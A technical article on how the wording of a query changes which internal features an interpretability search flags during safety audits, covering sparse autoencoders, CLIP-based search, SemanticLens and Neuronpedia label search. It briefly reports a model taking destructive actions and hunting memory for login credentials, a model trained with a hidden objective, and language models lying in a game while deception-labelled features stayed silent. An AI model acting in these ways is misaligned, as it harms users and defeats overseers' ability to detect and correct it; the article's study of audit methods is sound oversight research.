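# How query wording changes which internal features a safety search flags

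## What a search of a model's internals is, and how to measure its dependence on wording

A safety auditor can search the inside of an AI model by typing words. If the auditor enters "deception", a search tool returns a ranked list of the internal parts of the model that best match the word. Searching for "lying" and then "misleading the user" may produce two more lists, with only partial agreement among the three. Some of the difference is legitimate, because lying is only one way to deceive, but some may come only from how the tool turns phrases into numbers. An auditor who cannot tell these causes apart does not know which parts of the model to examine more closely, or which parts the search missed.

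Real audits depend on such choices. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card (a long safety report) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. To find out why the model sometimes took destructive actions, its researchers tested a panel of internal features that they "expected might be relevant based on their interpretations". A feature that mattered but had an unhelpful description was unlikely to be included.

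### Activations, components and labels

As a model processes an input, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A component is any internal unit a search can return: a neuron, a direction in the space of activations, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder.

Single neurons are hard to search because one neuron often responds to several unrelated subjects. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to represent the activations using a few active units out of many thousands. In the version that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position*, an encoder turns an activation vector x into a vector z, which can be much longer. It sets all but the K largest entries of z to zero, and a decoder reconstructs x from the entries that remain. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error. Each position in z is one feature. Peng and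 colleagues distinguish a feature, which is a number, from a concept, which is a characteristic that people can put into words. A feature is interpretable when its value tracks the presence of a single concept, and not every feature is interpretable.

An SAE has too many features for people to read through, so a language model usually writes a short label for each. The model receives texts on which the feature is high and texts on which it is low, and must name what the high ones share. Because the label summarises only some examples, it may be too narrow, too broad or wrong.

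A search tool needs embeddings to compare a query with labels or pictures. An embedding is a vector that represents a text or an image, and an encoder network places these vectors so that similar meanings lie close together. CLIP, the best-known such encoder, puts images and sentences into one shared space. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). When both vectors have length one, as in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026), the cosine equals the dot product.

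Researchers can instead train a probe, a simple classifier that uses only the model's activations to distinguish examples with some property from examples without it, such as honest and dishonest answers. Probes work well for properties that people can name in advance. Peng and colleagues cite a comparison over 113 classification tasks in which probes on SAE features did no better than probes on the raw activations. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the property, but not that the model uses that information.

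The standard score for a probe or any other detector is the AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, measured an AUC of 0.88 for CLIP at ranking photographs that contain an object above photographs that lack it. A high AUC does not guarantee that the top results are correct. When they searched for images with both a car and a cow, the AUC was 0.92, yet five of the first ten images lacked at least one of the two. For "cat and dog" the AUC was lower, 0.85, but all of the first ten images contained both animals.

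In steering, researchers raise or lower a component's activation to test whether it affects the model's behaviour. Changes in opposite directions can have the same effect. In one episode, Claude Mythos Preview was looking through a computer's memory for login credentials. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened a feature for "unsafe and risky code", the model did this less because it refused more often. Weakening the feature also reduced the behaviour, because the model then went about the task by ordinary means.

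### Where wording enters

Wording most obviously enters a search through the query, which is often placed in a template such as "a photo of a [concept]". *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares a query with the images that activate each component. Because the template's words also affect the query's embedding, the tool subtracts the score of the empty template (a null query).

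Wording also affects a search in other places that are easier to overlook. A label search compares the query with written descriptions of features, so a feature's rank can change when a different language model writes its description, even if the query stays the same. Neuronpedia, a public platform with more than 50 million searchable features and other vectors, offers label search and also lets users run their own text through a model to see which features activate. That text then serves as the query, and its setting, tone and length can all activate features unrelated to the trait being searched for. Finally, some probes start from a pair of opposed instructions, one honest and one deceptive, and the researcher has to phrase both.

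### Four ways to change a query

An auditor should want the list to hold still under some changes of wording and to move under others.

| Change | Example | Right response of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Template | "deception" → "a text about deception" | Stay the same |
| Synonym | "deception" → "deceit" | Stay nearly the same |
| Narrower or broader term | "deception" → "forging documents", or "dishonesty" | Change in part |
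| Negation | "misleading the user" → "not misleading the user" | Change sharply |

A template doesn't change what the auditor is looking for, so any change it causes in the results is an artefact. With a narrower term, the auditor is looking for something different. If "forging documents" returned the same ten components as "deception", the search would have ignored the more specific meaning. Stability alone is therefore a poor goal, since a tool that returned the same list for every query would be perfectly stable but useless.

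People mix these changes when they word queries. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators*, Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2021) studied web queries that crowd workers wrote from short descriptions of something to look up, with an average of 57.7 distinct queries per description. Of the changes between pairs of queries, 57% kept the meaning (a paraphrase, a new word order, keywords in place of a full question) and 43% altered it, by moving to a narrower or broader term or to a neighbouring aspect. When Penha and colleagues applied only meaning-preserving changes, the quality of the document rankings fell by about 20% on average. That figure measures the quality of the results and can't be converted into a number of results that changed.

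Synonyms are the least reliable of the four, because exact ones are rare. Penha and colleagues also had software replace words with their synonyms from WordNet, a large dictionary database, then checked the new queries by hand. They accepted only 37% on one test set and 36% on the other. Anyone who reports that a feature search is unstable under synonyms therefore has to show first that the substitutions preserved the query's meaning.

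Negation causes the opposite problem, in which lists that should change hardly do. Alshehri and colleagues used CLIP to rank a set of photographs and compared the rankings from different queries by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. A trivial rephrasing gave 0.95. Replacing "a X" with "no X" gave 0.94, so it changed the ranking about as little as a rephrasing did. Replacing one of the two objects in a query gave 0.47 (a chart caption in the same paper puts it at 0.64), and an unrelated query gave 0.27. The scores depended on which things the query mentioned and hardly at all on how it combined them. These are rankings of images, so they do not directly show how a list of components would change, but a search by cosine similarity over embedded components uses the same kind of score.

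Other encoders have the same weakness. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports that in two models for audio and text, a negated query was at least as close to its affirmative version as to a paraphrase with the same meaning. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that text encoders give "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" a high cosine similarity. Auditors rarely type a bare negation, but they may well type "withholding information without lying", which an encoder of this type will probably treat as a query about lying.

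### Comparing two lists

The simplest measure of agreement is overlap, also known as the Jaccard index, which is the number of components that two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If the top ten components for "deception" and the top ten for "lying" have six in common, each list has four of its own. That makes 6 + 4 + 4 = 14 different components, so the overlap is 6/14, or about 0.43. This is lower than 0.6 because every mismatch adds two components to the denominator. With nine shared components out of ten, the overlap is 9/11, or about 0.82.

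Overlap ignores order, and order matters to an auditor who has time to inspect only the first three results. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, proposed rank-biased overlap (RBO) for lists that share only some items. At each depth d, let A_d be the number of items common to the first d places of both lists, divided by d. RBO is a weighted sum of these values:

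RBO = (1 − p) · (A₁ + p·A₂ + p²·A₃ + …)

The parameter p lies between 0 and 1, and a small p puts nearly all the weight on the first few places. In the worked case, the plain overlap is 0.43 wherever the six shared components fall in the two lists. If they appear in the same order in both lists, RBO with p = 0.9 and ten places is 0.60 when they fill places 1 to 6 and 0.13 when they fill places 5 to 10.

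RBO can mislead in two ways. First, its sum runs to infinity but real lists are finite, so identical lists of length k score only 1 − p^k unless the analyst corrects for the missing tail, as *Don't Measure Once* (2026) points out. For ten places and p = 0.9, the maximum is 0.65, so the 0.60 above is close to perfect. Second, features with identical labels get identical scores in a label search, and the software must put them in some order, often by ID number. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) shows that sorting by ID inflates the similarity, because tied items then appear in the same order in both lists even though their scores give no basis for that order. The paper gives versions of the formula that handle ties properly.

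Spearman correlation, which Alshehri and colleagues used, compares whole rankings. Two rankings of thousands of items can have a correlation of 0.95 and still differ considerably in their first ten, so the correlation cannot replace a measure of overlap.

All of these measures compare one list with another. Recall compares a list with the truth. If researchers already know of eight components that carry a trait, and four of them appear in the top ten, recall at 10 is 0.5. (Some authors use the name more loosely. Neece, Smetana and Khazanovich (2026), in *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards*, count the share of queries that bring up at least one correct item, which is a much easier target.)

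A known set is hard to get. Anthropic researchers showed one way to start when they trained a model to have a hidden objective, then had four teams investigate the model in a blind auditing game. This training establishes the right answer at the level of behaviour, but computing the recall of a feature search also requires working out which components carry the objective, for example by steering.

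Without such a set, the overlap between two lists is little evidence of whether either contains the relevant components. In the worked case, the six components that the lists share could all be among the eight relevant ones, or neither list could contain any of the eight. Two lists with nothing in common could each contain four of the eight. Lists can also agree on irrelevant components. *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025) discusses retrievability, the tendency of some documents to rank near the top for many different queries. A feature with a broad, safety-related label could similarly appear under "deception", "lying" and "misleading the user" without doing anything when the model deceives.

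*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. The researchers had language models play a game in which a player with a secret role gains by lying about it, and examined features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. Features labeled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive through most of the lies. The only feature that reliably became active was about secrecy in interactions. The researchers call their findings preliminary, but any sensible set of synonyms for "deception" would have kept returning the inactive features, and an auditor who took the agreement between searches as confirmation would have monitored the wrong features.

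### How far a rewording can move a score

For searches that rank by cosine similarity, a short calculation limits the damage. Let q and q′ be the embeddings of two queries, both of length one, with cosine similarity r. The squared distance between them is

‖q − q′‖² = 1 + 1 − 2r = 2 − 2r.

A component with a unit-length embedding c scores c·q under one query and c·q′ under the other. The difference is c·(q − q′). A dot product can never exceed the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and c has length one, so

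|c·q − c·q′| ≤ √(2 − 2r).

At r = 0.95, which most people would take to indicate near-synonyms, the limit is √0.1, or about 0.32. At r = 0.99, it is still about 0.14.

Those numbers are large relative to the range of real scores, which cover only a small part of the scale from −1 to 1. Neece and colleagues used CLIP to compare accident descriptions with generated images of highway hazards. Matching pairs averaged 0.243 and mismatched pairs averaged 0.178, each with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The difference of 0.065 is about a fifth of what the bound allows at r = 0.95. The researchers attributed the narrow range to the similarity of their images, which all showed construction sites. A search for deception has a similar problem because the features for fraud, secrecy, flattery and manipulation are all close to one another. More varied material does not remove the problem entirely,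 since *Modest-Align* (2025) also found CLIP scores bunched together in four general image collections.

A component reaches this worst-case bound only if its embedding points exactly along the difference between the two queries, and few will. If component embeddings were spread evenly over a space of 1,024 dimensions, a common size, the typical shift at r = 0.95 would be 0.32 divided by √1,024, or about 0.01. Real embeddings are not spread evenly, so the typical shift has to be measured. The scores of similar components also tend to move together. If the cosine similarity between two components is t, the gap between their scores can change by at most 2√((1 − t)(1 − r)), which is 0.14 for t = 0.9 and r = 0.95.

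A shift of 0.01 can be enough to reorder a list. If the scores of 65,000 features followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.044, the spread that Neece and colleagues measured for mismatched pairs, tenth and eleventh place would be only about 0.001 apart. Typical shifts of 0.01 would then change which features made the top 10, even though no single score had moved noticeably.

An auditor cannot tell from r which kind of rewording took place. Alshehri and colleagues found that adding "not" moved CLIP's embedding of a query by 0.31 of its length, which corresponds to r ≈ 0.95. A negated query can therefore be as close to the original as one would expect a synonym to be. Synonyms can also be further from the original than expected. *CRCE* (2025) shows that prompts for a single concept are scattered across CLIP's space rather than clustered around a centre. To use the bound, an auditor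 has to compute r for the actual phrases and encoder.

This limit also applies only where the score is a cosine similarity between embeddings. When a tool runs example text through the model, the score is an activation, and two sentences with similar embeddings may still activate quite different features. Rewording the instructions used to build a probe changes its training data, and no comparably simple limit holds for how much the trained probe's direction can change.

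## Searching by similarity to the examples that activate a component

A search is easiest to analyse when the query is its only text. Dreyer and colleagues' SemanticLens compares the auditor's words with images, not with labels written by a language model. When two queries return different lists, the difference therefore comes from the query, its template or the encoder. The experiments use image classifiers and concepts such as snouts, watermarks and palm trees.

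### From a neuron to a vector

The method needs the network under inspection, a collection of images, and a separate CLIP-type model to act as encoder.

1. Run the collection through the network and keep, for each neuron, the images on which its activation is highest.
2. Crop each image to the part that matters. A photograph that activates a neuron for wheels also shows a road and a sky. A technique called Concept Relevance Propagation traces the activation back to the pixels behind it, and the tool cuts away everything that contributes less than 1% of the highest contribution.
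3. Encode the crops and average the resulting vectors. The ImageNet experiments use 30 crops per neuron, since the quality of the results levels off somewhere above 20.
4. Encode the query and the null query, and rank the neurons by the difference of two cosine similarities.

If v is a neuron's averaged vector, q the query and n the null query, the score is

a(v) = cos(v, q) − cos(v, n).

Averaging reduces the influence of stray background, but it also gives neurons with more varied images a higher score for the same average match. If every crop's vector has length one, the cosine between the query and the averaged vector is the mean cosine between the query and the crops, divided by the length of the averaged vector. That length is √(C + (1 − C)/30), where C is the mean similarity between pairs of crops, so it is smaller when the images are more varied. For example, a neuron with similar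 images (C = 0.8) and an average match of 0.25 scores 0.28 before null subtraction. A neuron with more varied images (C = 0.5) and a worse average match of 0.22 scores 0.31 and ranks higher. Null subtraction doesn't correct this, because the same length divides both terms. Dreyer and colleagues use C to measure how clear a neuron's theme is, and it would help an auditor to check it alongside the score.

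### Three kinds of snout

To demonstrate the search, Dreyer and colleagues queried the last layer of each of the four blocks of ResNet50v2, a classifier trained on ImageNet, with "animal snout", "dog snout", "cat snout", "leopard fur" and "animal fur". For each query they show the ten best-matching neurons with example images and scores. They conclude that the search can distinguish a general term from a specific one, and a dog's snout from a cat's.

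The queries in the demonstration are narrower, broader and neighbouring terms, so their lists should differ. The demonstration is evidence that the search responds to meaning, but it doesn't test whether the results are stable under rewording, because it has no near-synonym such as "dog muzzle" that should return the same list. It also shows the lists as pictures, without counting the neurons they share.

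Another result in the same paper suggests that stability could be hard to get for concepts that match many neurons. When the researchers gave every neuron in the last layer its best-matching label, 146 of the 2,048 neurons were labelled "dog". If two wordings of a "dog" query each picked ten of the 146 more or less at random, the two top-10 lists would share fewer than one neuron on average, even though every neuron on both lists would be a valid match. Low overlap would then reflect a short list and a large number of dog neurons, and the auditor would learn more from a longer list, or from grouping similar neurons before comparing. But grouping could combine neurons that have different functions. As Dreyer and colleagues point out, the encoder can represent two neurons as similar even when the model uses them differently. For example, the stripes of a zebra and of a striped fish are semantically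 close, but a classifier uses them to recognise different animals.

### When subtracting the null query removes the template

We can work out whether the null query cancels the template by assuming that the encoder adds a template vector t to a concept vector c and then scales the sum to length one. Real text encoders combine words in more complicated ways, so the result is only a guide.

Write T for the length of t and N for the length of t + c, and let v have length one. The score becomes

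a(v) = v·(t + c)/N − v·t/T.

Multiplying by N, which is the same for every neuron, leaves the ranking unchanged and gives

v·c + (1 − N/T)·(v·t).

The auditor wants to rank neurons by v·c alone. The template drops out of the ranking in two cases. The first is when all neurons are equally similar to the template, so v·t adds the same constant to every neuron's score, but then the template wasn't affecting the ranking to begin with. The second is when N equals T, which isn't guaranteed because it requires the concept vector to point slightly against the template (t·c = −‖c‖²/2).

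If c and t are at right angles, N is always larger than T, so the factor in front of v·t is negative. The subtraction then removes too much, and neurons whose images resemble the template's own words, such as "close up", drop in the ranking. The factor is −0.12 when c is half as long as t, −0.41 when the two are equally long, and −1.24 when c is twice as long as t. Without any subtraction the factor is 1, so in the last case the null query increases the template's influence in size.

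An auditor can check whether subtraction helps by measuring the cosine between the query and the null query. When c and t are at right angles, this cosine equals T/N, and subtraction helps as long as it is above 0.5. Multiplying the null score by the cosine before subtracting removes the template exactly. This deletes everything in the query that points in the template's direction, including any part of the concept that does.

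Subtracting the null query's score does not reduce the effect of changing the concept word. If two queries share a null query, its score cancels when they are compared, so the earlier limit on how far a score can move, √(2 − 2r), is unchanged.

### Averaging several templates

Dreyer and colleagues rarely rely on one template. They embed the concept in several and average the vectors. For ranking purposes, this does the same as running one search per template and averaging the scores. Let e₁ to e_m be the query's embeddings in m templates, each of length one, and let ē be their mean. Then

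cos(v, ē) = (1/‖ē‖) · (1/m) · (v·e₁ + … + v·e_m).

The second part is the average of the cosine scores. The first part depends on the templates and not on the neuron, so it stretches all scores by the same factor and cannot reorder them. Averaging embeddings is therefore cheaper than averaging scores and loses nothing. (Combining the ranks of several lists is another procedure and can give another order.)

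The equivalence is not exact if the software averages the vectors before scaling them to length one, because templates with longer vectors then count for more. Rescaling the mean to length one also matters when the search uses a cut-off or a null query. Two templates whose embeddings have a cosine of 0.8 have a mean of length 0.95, so rescaling it raises every score by about 5%. The averaged null query has a different length, so rescaling changes the two terms of the score by different factors and can shift the ranking slightly.

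### What the template ablation measured

The paper's one experiment on templates is an ablation, in which the researchers switch off part of the method to see what it contributes. The task is to choose the best label for each neuron. The experiment covers the first 200 neurons in the final feature layer of five image classifiers (two ResNets and three VGGs) and uses three sets of labels: ImageNet's 1,000 class names, 1,344 labels from the Broden dataset and 531 from the Paco dataset.

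Dreyer and colleagues graded the labels by having an image generator draw 40 pictures of each label and measuring how strongly the neuron responded. The grade is 1 if the chosen label's pictures activate the neuron more than those of any other label, and 0 if they activate it least. Randomly chosen labels average about 0.16 across the fifteen combinations of network and label set.

The researchers ran the same test on CLIP-Dissect, an older method by Oikarinen and Weng. CLIP scores every image in a collection against every candidate label, and CLIP-Dissect picks the label whose scores best follow the neuron's activations across the images, without averaging anything into a single vector. The table gives each method's grades at its best setting.

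| Method | Encoder | No template | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | OpenAI's CLIP | 0.454 | 0.518 |
| SemanticLens | LAION's CLIP | 0.435 | 0.491 |
| SemanticLens | MobileCLIP | 0.497 | 0.542 |
| CLIP-Dissect | OpenAI's CLIP | 0.578 | 0.588 |
| CLIP-Dissect | LAION's CLIP | 0.573 | 0.582 |
| CLIP-Dissect | MobileCLIP | 0.576 | 0.581 |

Templates raise SemanticLens's score by 0.045 to 0.064 and CLIP-Dissect's by 0.01 or less. In another setting, CLIP-Dissect with MobileCLIP scores 0.576 with or without templates, so the paper's statement that templates always help is slightly too strong. Templates plausibly help CLIP-Dissect less because a template raises or lowers the scores of most photographs together, which preserves the pattern that CLIP-Dissect relies on.

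Changing the encoder affects the score about as much as adding templates does. With templates, SemanticLens scores 0.491 with the worst encoder and 0.542 with the best; without them, it scores 0.435 and 0.497. The choice of method matters more than either, since CLIP-Dissect's lowest score in the ablation, 0.569, is higher than SemanticLens's best. The paper reports a standard error of about 0.03 for most of these SemanticLens averages. For the 0.542 average, this matches the error calculated from the spread across the fifteen combinations, so it reflects how much the networks and label sets differ from one another rather than the uncertainty in the gain from templates.

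It is unclear what "template" means in this table. The ablation's text and caption name a single template, "a photograph of a [concept]", but the benchmark described just before it uses the average of four: the bare concept, "[concept]-like", "a [concept]" and "an image of a close up of [concept]". The ablation probably used the four-template average too, because its score with templates, 0.542, matches the average of the benchmark's fifteen SemanticLens scores. ("Photograph of a [concept]" is also the prompt that produced the test pictures, which may explain the confusion.) If so, the gain of 0.045 combines the effects of adding words and averaging, and the ablation can't separate them.

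The larger difficulty for an auditor is that the experiment evaluates which label is chosen for each neuron, whereas a search ranks neurons for a given query. A template that raises some neurons' scores more than others' could reshuffle every top-10 list without changing any neuron's best label. Many neurons could also change label while the lists for the few queries an auditor cares about hardly change. A gain from 0.497 to 0.542 therefore can't be converted into a number of components gained or lost.

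The same asymmetry applies to the null query. A neuron's null score is the same for every label, so subtracting it cannot change which label scores highest. It can only push the neuron below a cut-off, leaving it unlabelled. Dreyer and colleagues write that the subtraction makes labelling more faithful and refer to these experiments, but none of the experiments compares results with and without the subtraction. In a search, null scores differ between neurons, so the subtraction does change the ranking, and the case for its benefit there rests on the argument about t and c above.

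### Auditing with lists of words

A single query finds components for one concept. To audit a whole decision, Dreyer and colleagues write two lists of phrases, one "valid" and one "spurious", and score every relevant neuron against both. For the ImageNet class "Ox", the valid list has 16 entries, including "curved horns", "wide muzzle" and "large muscular body". The spurious list includes "palm tree", "cart", "savanna" and "indian person". A neuron's valid score is its highest score against any phrase on the valid list, and its spurious score is its highest against any phrase on the spurious list. Ideally, every neuron that matters for the decision has a valid score above zero and a spurious score below zero. A person inspects the neurons that match neither list.

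Because a neuron's score is the maximum across all phrases, adding a phrase can raise the score but never lower it, so longer lists flag more neurons. Suppose each phrase had a 5% chance of scoring above zero for an unrelated neuron, independently of the others. With 16 phrases, 56% of unrelated neurons would match at least one phrase, and with 32 phrases, 81% would. Real phrases overlap in meaning, so the increase is slower. Someone who pads a list of harmful traits with synonyms will still find more harmful-looking components in any model, and scores from lists of different lengths aren't comparable. Exact repeats, such as the second "carriage" in the spurious list for "Ox", don't affect a maximum, though they would affect an average.

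If the list of search terms is too short, it can miss what a neuron responds to. Before the audit, the researchers had labelled the neurons behind "Ox" with a list of some fifty terms, such as horns, hooves, ploughing, grasslands and the names of breeds. Three important neurons scored no higher on any of these terms than on an empty prompt. The researchers inspected the images for these unmatched neurons and found that the neurons responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, none of which was on the list. The researchers added all three to their list of spurious terms only after this inspection.

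The researchers also tested whether the flagged concepts affect the classifier. The classifier's "Ox" output easily separated pictures of real oxen from generated pictures of a single spurious item with no ox, with AUCs above 0.98. For pictures that combined an Indian person, a cart and palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "Ox" was among the classifier's top five guesses for more than half of them. A second network, VGG-16, had no neuron that matched "palm tree", and adding palm trees affected its output much less. The word-based scores therefore predicted the networks' behaviour, at least in this case.

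Results were less encouraging for a skin cancer classifier. The researchers used a list of labels to identify neurons for artefacts such as rulers, plasters and reddened skin, and removed 40 of the layer's 512 neurons. The list was generous with synonyms, including "ruler", "ruler visible", "measuring scale" and "measurement scale bar". The network nevertheless remained nearly as sensitive to the artefacts as before. A red tint still cut its accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20%, and only retraining on altered images brought a large improvement. Either the list missed components that encoded the artefacts, or the remaining neurons encoded them jointly and none matched the words individually. In both cases, an auditor would have been wrong to treat the 40 neurons as the complete set.

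Anyone repeating such an audit also needs to know which templates and cut-offs to use, and these differ between the paper's analyses.

| Analysis | Templates | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Snout search | "[concept]", "a [concept]", "an image of a close up of [concept]" | None (ten best shown) |
| Count of neurons per category | The same three and "[concept]-like" | 0.025 |
| Graph of concepts behind "Ox" | "[concept]", "[concept]-like", "an image of [concept]" | 0.01 |
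| Audit of "Ox" | "[concept]", "an image of [concept]" | 0 |

A neuron with a score of 0.02 is given a concept in the graph but is counted as having none. Each set of templates also puts the scores on a different scale. The paper does not explain these choices, which may have been made only for convenience, but anyone searching for a safety-relevant trait would need to fix them in advance.

### How wording affects CLIP itself

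SemanticLens is sensitive to wording because its encoder is. Researchers have studied CLIP-type encoders much more than component searches. Most of that work measures classification, in which the model compares a picture with a sentence for each class and chooses the class whose sentence is closest.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Variants of Prompts for Vision-Language Models*, had GPT-4 write 1,000 templates that vary in six ways and tested them with CLIP on eleven datasets. For each kind of variation, they divided the templates into groups, such as those with and without an article, and computed how far the other groups fell short of the best one, as a percentage of the best group's accuracy. The last three columns below give the mean shortfall over all eleven datasets, then the shortfalls for ImageNet and for EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs.

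| Variation | Example | Mean gap (%) | ImageNet (%) | EuroSAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | "a photo of a flower" / "a photo of flower" | 3.0 | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| Word for "photo" | "photo" / "image" | 6.5 | 4.2 | 22.7 |
| Length | with or without "a type of flower" | 6.3 | 1.0 | 25.2 |
| Person | "we take a photo" / "she takes a photo" | 4.5 | 2.7 | 8.2 |
| Tense | "takes" / "took" | 2.9 | 0.1 | 17.6 |
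| Sentiment | "soft" / "harsh" texture | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Most of these changes don't alter the concept, so they should not have affected accuracy. Longer and emotional templates do add information, so part of their effect is legitimate. The study's "synonym" change replaces the word "photo" and keeps the class names the same. On satellite images, which are far from CLIP's training data, even changing the tense of a verb reduces accuracy by 18%. The crops that activate a neuron can also be unusual images, so the milder ImageNet figures may not apply to them.

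Changing the name of the concept can matter as much as changing the template. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025), in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, tested SigLIP 2, a newer encoder of the same type, on ImageNet. With class names alone, accuracy was 81.1% for the dataset's original names and 83.5% for names OpenAI had rewritten to be less ambiguous. Single templates ranged from 79.9% ("a origami [concept]") to 84.5% ("itap of a [concept]", internet shorthand for "I took a picture"). Averaging eight prompts gave 85.1%, better than any one of them, while using only the closest prompt for each image gave 83.9%. The average is therefore the better choice for rewordings of one concept. The "Ox" audit uses the maximum for a different reason, which is that horns and hooves are different things and no neuron should have to match both.

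Volkov and colleagues calculated that choosing the best template for every class would raise accuracy to 90.0%, but their examples show that intuition would be little help to an auditor in finding those templates. For "polecat", the best template was the origami one, at 84% against 52% for the runner-up, even though the dataset contains no origami polecats. Only 32% of the images in that class are labelled correctly, so the template was probably matching the labelling errors. Tuning a deception query until it returns the expected components risks the same mistake.

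An older experiment is closer in design to a component search. Gupta, Vuillecard and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of Vision-Language Models for Improving Gaze Following*, looked for images of a person performing an action, such as speaking, reading or hugging. For each action, they ranked the images by similarity to a fixed phrase, much as SemanticLens ranks neurons against a query, and measured how highly the correct images ranked. They varied both the template and the word for the action, for example replacing "speaking" with "talking" or "narrating". No template was best for all actions, and for some actions changing the synonym changed performance substantially. Averaging over the phrasings always beat the worst template and often beat the best one, at least with BLIP-2, the strongest of the three encoders tested.

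The effect of a poor template depends on the encoder. *Hyper3-CLIP* (Mahmood, Rueda-Toicen and colleagues, 2026) compared three related models on datasets of food, birds and flowers. The researchers' own model averaged 3.3% accuracy with the customary short templates, such as "flowers : [concept].", and 42.1% with "a photo of a [concept]." The other two models improved by only three to four points. The researchers suspect that training on phrases of several words left their model's text encoder unprepared for terse ones. In a component search, where nobody knows the right answers, an encoder that failed this badly would still return a list of ten neurons. Testing the encoder on ordinary pictures with known answers before using it in the search makes such a failure easy to catch.

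The most recent result suggests that a template mostly misplaces information rather than removing it. *DEFTS* (Zeng, 2026) compared two ways of classifying images with CLIP's text embeddings on twelve datasets, using three levels of template: the class name alone, "a photo of a [class]", and templates written by hand for each dataset. The usual method assigns each image to the class whose sentence embedding is closest, and its accuracy rose as the templates improved. The other method uses the sentences only to define a subspace, which contains all the vectors one can build by adding and scaling the class embeddings. It projects the images into this subspace and assigns each one to the class whose labelled examples have the nearest mean. Its accuracy was usually higher and hardly depended on the template.

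The additive assumption from before offers an explanation. If every class embedding is a scaled copy of t + c for that class, the subspace contains all the differences between concept vectors, since t cancels when one sum is subtracted from another. These differences separate the classes, and they are in the subspace whatever t is. The template affects only the position of each query within the subspace. However, Zeng needed labelled images to correct the position. The equivalent in a safety audit would be components already known to carry the trait, which are what the auditor is trying to find.

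### From snouts to deception

The algebra above holds for any concept because it doesn't depend on the query's subject. Null subtraction can overshoot for "deception" as well as "snout", averaging templates ranks components the same way as averaging scores, and longer lists flag more components. The CLIP studies also give good reason to expect that the word for the trait will matter at least as much as the template around it. But the sizes of these effects were measured on visible objects and actions, so they may not hold for traits like deception.

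Abstract queries can return components that respond to visible things associated with a concept. When Dreyer and colleagues searched for "Hamburg", they got neurons that respond to ships and harbours, which makes sense for a port city, but these neurons would presumably respond to Rotterdam as well. A search for "deception" might return components for masks or whispering in a vision model, and for the vocabulary of fraud and betrayal in a language model, rather than for the act of deceiving. A template can make this worse, because "a text about deception" describes an essay on lying better than it describes a lie, whereas "a photo of a snout" describes a picture that shows a snout.

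A fixed cut-off is also more likely to exclude abstract components. Dreyer and colleagues found that, in VGG-16, neurons for very abstract concepts and neurons that respond to several things at once tended to score low on every phrase, so an audit that discards everything below 0.025 would be more likely to miss them.

To test a neuron for snouts, researchers can have an image generator draw 40 snouts, which the neuron should respond to. They can also have a language model write 40 passages about deception, but these test whether a component responds to the topic. Testing whether it responds to the model's own deception requires cases in which the model being inspected is deceiving someone, and these are much harder to produce and verify.

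The researchers note that their method could also be applied to the features of sparse autoencoders. With a language model, one would collect the passages on which a feature is most active, crop each to the relevant words, and average their embeddings. Cropping helps with snouts because all the evidence is inside the crop, but the evidence that a statement is a lie can be outside it. For example, "The backup finished without errors" reads the same whether or not it is true, and the log file that contradicts it may be several pages earlier. If the passage is cropped to that sentence, the encoder cannot distinguish a lie from a true report, however the auditor words the query.

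## Searching the written labels of language-model features

Most public tools for searching a language model's features compare the auditor's query with each feature's label, not with the text that activates the feature. Another language model wrote the label after reading some of that text. Searching labels takes little compute, because the tool embeds each one only once, and the auditor can read the results quickly. But each match then depends on the label's wording as well as the query's, and the auditor didn't choose the label's wording and usually can't change it.

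### From activating text to a ranked list

A label search takes four steps.

1. Run the model over a large body of text and record where each feature is active.
2. For each feature, collect the excerpts on which it is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. The answer becomes the label.
3. Embed every label and store the vectors.
4. Embed the auditor's query with the same encoder and rank the features by cosine similarity between query and label.

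*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two steps as the prominent way to explain features and lists faults that earlier studies found in it. Labels can be too broad, miss how a feature affects the model's output, or fail to distinguish one feature from another. Meng and colleagues wanted to use Neuronpedia's labels as training data, but the labels varied so much in reliability that the team first used a language model to filter out the poor ones.

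Wording affects the score twice. Suppose the auditor rewords the query, the labeller rewords the label, and the cosines between old and new versions are r_q for the query and r_l for the label. Applying the earlier limit once to each change shows that the score can move by at most

√(2 − 2r_q) + √(2 − 2r_l).

Rewording the query tends to move features with similar labels up or down the list together, while rewording one feature's label moves only that feature. An auditor can try a new query in seconds and see what changes. But a feature whose label happens to be poorly worded for search will rank low under many sensible queries, and the auditor can't tell from the results that it is missing.

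### Neuronpedia and Goodfire

Neuronpedia calls its label search "Search Explanations". *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, April 2025) described it as an existing way to search the platform, and it was still available in 2026. According to the project's README, as reproduced by the software directory ecosyste.ms, the site embeds queries with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, set to 256 dimensions. In the README's example, a search for "cat" also returns "feline", "tabby" and "animal". These are a synonym, a narrower term and a broader term. This range helps someone who is exploring, but the ranking doesn't indicate which kind of match each result is.

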